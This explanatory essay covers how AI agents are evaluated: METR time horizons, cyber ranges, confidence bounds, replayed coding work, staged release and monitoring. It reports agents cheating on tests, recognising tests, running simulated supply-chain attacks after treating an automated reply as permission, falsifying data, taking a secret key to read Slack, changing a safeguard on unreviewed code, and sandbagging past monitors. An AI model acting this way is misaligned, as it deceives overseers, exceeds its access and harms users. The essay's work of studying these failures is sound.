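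For example, an agent might attempt ten long tasks, solving two properly, failing two and cheating on six. Its success rate would be 20% if testers counted cheating as failure, 50% if they excluded the six attempts with cheating, and 80% if they counted cheating as success.

A company that wants working software should use the 20%, because a program that fools its tests is no use to a customer. Dropping the attempts looks neutral, but it assumes that the agent would have done equally well on the tasks where it cheated, and agents probably cheat most where honest work is hardest. For Sol, dropping them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Someone asking about the model's ceiling has a harder problem. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so the best it could have done lies anywhere between 20% and 80%. (The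 exploits do demonstrate some skill at finding flaws in software, which a security evaluator would want to record separately.)

METR considers none of its three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

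Other agents besides Sol have cheated. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and the coding agents that fetched published fixes from GitHub also passed without doing the repair. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A tester could therefore reduce cheating with clearer instructions, but the result would then apply to an agent given those instructions.

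### When the tests are too short

METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the suite it used for Sol. Only 5 of that suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. With five tasks, one more success can move the pass rate from 40% to 60%, across the 50% line.

The problem appeared before Sol. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. *How to game the METR plot* adds that, because of the shape of the fitted curve, solving one more task is almost guaranteed to keep a new model on the trend line. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon by training it on the few kinds of task that most affect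 the estimate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update METR published in November 2026 that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

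Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon therefore applies to work that a program can check, and a company shouldn't assume that an agent can handle a week of other work.

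### Clean tasks and messy work

Test tasks can be too easy in ways other than length. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizon reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require an agent to conserve a scarce resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR based its human completion times on a very small and unrepresentative group.

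METR accepts much of this. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because a time horizon measured the same way for every model can still show that one agent handles harder programming tasks than another, even if neither figure applies in a real workplace.

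Naam argues something similar in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Agents there complete much shorter tasks than METR's figures suggest, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that agents could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly than the METR trend predicts.

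Data from real work are better evidence about deployment than any benchmark, but they also have a selection problem, because staff choose which tasks to give an agent. As models improve, staff may hand over vaguer and riskier tasks of the same nominal length, which would keep the success rate flat even as the agent gets better. Even so, buyers should discount a benchmark horizon heavily until they have results from their own work.

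A measure based on spending avoids the need for ever longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the apparent gains of the two oldest were noise. The measure also gives credit for partial progress, but so far it is based on one contest and a very uncertain estimate of what human work costs.

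### Agents that recognise a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that signs of test recognition had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest level. The tests differed, so these figures don't form a single trend. In a replay of ordinary coding work, Astra's rate was only 9.6%.

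Recognition matters if it changes behaviour. Let p be the rate of misbehaviour when the agent doesn't recognise the test, q the rate when it does, and r the share of runs in which it does. Then

rate in the test = (1 − r)p + rq.

If p is 4%, q is zero and r is 50%, the test shows 2%, half the rate to expect in use. A test can also overstate the rate, because an agent that believes it is in a toy environment may be careless. If p is 1%, q is 9% and r is still 50%, the test shows 5%, five times the rate to expect in use. OpenAI acknowledges both possibilities.

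Evaluators can estimate p by looking only at runs without signs of recognition. This works only if the model writes down what it has noticed, and the remaining runs may be the easier or duller ones. In Apollo's tests on a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that recognition was too common for low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

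### A supply-chain attack in a simulation

Before OpenAI released Astra, AISI used a simulation to test whether the model would attack targets outside its task. The scenario was based on real incidents in which agents had tried to put malicious code into public software, a kind of supply-chain attack. The agent was given a difficult cybersecurity challenge that previous attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated all the tool responses, so the agent could not reach any real systems. The cyber classifiers that normally block such activity were off.

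Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

None of these percentages is the rate at which a deployed model attacks anyone. Suppose that one session in 10,000 puts a deployed agent in a situation like the simulated one, and that the safeguards miss 5% of attacks. The expected rate would then be

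0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0000015,

or about 1.5 attacks per million sessions. The simulation supplies only the 0.292. Testing without safeguards is still worthwhile, because it shows how much depends on them. If the classifiers failed completely, this rate would be 20 times as high.

Even the 0.292 depends on details of the set-up. OpenAI's system card reports an earlier AISI count of 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A company can easily add the same precaution. Astra also often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employee who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the result is more relevant to agents that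 run unattended.

Astra also often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was rightly convinced that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI can't yet say whether it attacked only in those cases. But an agent's belief that it is in a simulation is not very reassuring, because models in earlier incidents had called real systems simulated before attacking them.

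Models can rank differently from one test to another, even though comparing them under identical conditions should be safer than interpreting their absolute rates. OpenAI's own tests rank the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting, unauthorised target nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did.

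One possible reason is that AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. A weaker model that tried and failed would look better behaved. OpenAI's planted target was only about as hard as the easier tasks in the set, so ability mattered less in that test. The two tests also tempted the models in different ways, and a model may misbehave in one test but not the other. Anyone who claims that Astra is better or worse behaved than Sol therefore needs to specify the situation.

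### Tests without defenders

Missing safeguards and defenders also complicate capability tests. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its runs that weren't cut short. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break in.

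The result could overstate or understate how well the models would perform in real attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that helped the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network, one important Windows protection was disabled, and a faulty router setting gave them better access than AISI had intended. But a better harness, a larger budget or a skilled human partner might have improved their performance.

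AISI describes the results as minimum capabilities, which is reasonable for the ceiling question as long as its description of the test includes the router fault. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The Centre still told organisations to strengthen their defences, partly because many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

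### What a clean record allows

Suppose a test has none of these problems, and an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

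p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A company that then uses the agent 30,000 times could see about 300 failures, which would still be consistent with the test result. The company would need about 90,000 test runs without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in 30,000 uses.

By the same rule, a short run of successes proves little. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% on the same network. The approximation gives 25% because it is less accurate for small samples. AISI's 2 attacks in 500 runs are an observed failure rate of 0.4%, but the upper bound is about 1.3%.

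The evidence is weaker still if the runs are not independent. If the 300 runs are 50 tasks attempted six times each, and the agent always does the same thing on a given task, there are only 50 independent observations. The bound then rises from 1% to 6%, or 1,800 failures in 30,000 uses. Runs that exchange messages or find one another's leftover files can reduce the effective number of observations even further.

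Failures in use may also depend on one another. A refund desk might tolerate three hundred failures spread over a year, but the same number in one afternoon, after a change to the payment software, could overwhelm its staff. The bound also applies only to uses that resemble the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a request that makes the agent fail instead of drawing requests at random.

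### Reading the logs

Reading the logs is the most direct way to check whether an agent did the task as intended. METR uses keyword searches, language models and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The researchers inspected the logs with a language model's help and found agents that searched Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task, which pass rates alone would not have shown.

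Reviewers who read only the flagged runs can't tell how much cheating the flags missed, but they can estimate it by also reading a random sample of the unflagged runs. Suppose a test has 1,000 runs, of which 40 are flagged. If the reviewers read a random 100 of the other 960 and find no cheating, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the cheating rate in unflagged runs at about 3%, so up to 29 of them could still involve cheating. Even a few cheating runs on long tasks can substantially change a time-horizon estimate.

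Log reading can also help detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. Such evidence is weaker for Astra, which underperformed without detection when OpenAI told it to and is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. These results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do, not that it does so unprompted. Highly destructive actions usually show up in an agent's logs, but sandbagging can look exactly like an honest mistake.

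### Replaying real work

Evaluators can make a test more like real use by taking its tasks from real use. OpenAI collected 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending in the harness that staff use. A language model simulated the tools. A monitor rated each ending for misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

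Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Neither received any flags at level 4, the level that indicates a broader misaligned plan. In one of Astra's level 3 cases, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, Astra changed a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code.

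The replay avoids the artificial temptations of a planted target. To check how realistic it was, OpenAI had a second model compare each replay with the original and try to pick out the real one. The second model chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognized a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Among tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

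A more serious problem is that the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore come from worse detection. The monitor could also have missed cases at level 4, where it found none. If the monitor were perfect, zero cases in 54,218 tasks would put the upper bound on the level 4 rate at about 1 in 18,000. If it catches only a share c of cases, the bound for n tasks is 3/(nc), so a monitor that catches half of them doubles the bound to about 1 in 9,000.

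A replay also uses only past tasks, and people may give a stronger model harder ones. It covers one final turn, so it can't show what an agent would do over the following ten hours. OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about its internal use.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release replaces simulated use with a limited amount of real use. OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted deployment before it made them more widely available inside the company as coding agents.

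The 3/n rule suggests how fast to expand. If a stage of n uses produces no failures, the bound is 3/n, so a next stage k times as large could still bring up to

kn × 3/n = 3k

failures. Going from 1,000 uses to 10,000 risks up to 30 failures, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 risks up to 6. Smaller steps take longer but limit the damage from whatever the previous stage missed.

This calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones. A developer usually starts with staff or trusted customers, who are least likely to misuse the agent, so an early stage without failures provides little evidence about how the agent handles attackers. The calculation also assumes that someone notices each failure before the next stage begins. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its agents' breaches, and a release with weekly stages would have gone through a dozen of them in that time.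 Real use is also an unsuitable way to find the first failure if a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring after release can detect changes that earlier tests didn't cover, such as new tools or new kinds of customers. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, inside and outside the company.

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so most alerts may be false. Suppose it occurs in 0.063% of tasks, the rate of serious flags for Astra in the replay, which is about 630 cases in a million tasks. A monitor that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks would produce about 567 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so about 5% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise this share to about 36%. The number of alerts is a poor estimate of how often the agent misbehaves until people have checked them.

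A fall in the number of alerts can also mean either that a model behaves better or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models showed much less of this, METR said it could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra received fewer flags than Sol but is also harder to monitor, so either explanation is possible. OpenAI's other tests, including some it built after Astra's training had ended, suggest that better behaviour is the more likely explanation.

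A developer could plant known cases of misbehaviour in the monitored traffic, just as faults can be planted in code to test reviewers. This would help to show whether flags fell because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more. If the monitor catches the same share of planted cases from one model to the next while the flags fall, the improvement is probably real. The planted cases have to come from the new model, or from something that conceals its actions equally well, and the developer can't be sure it has found the model's best concealment.
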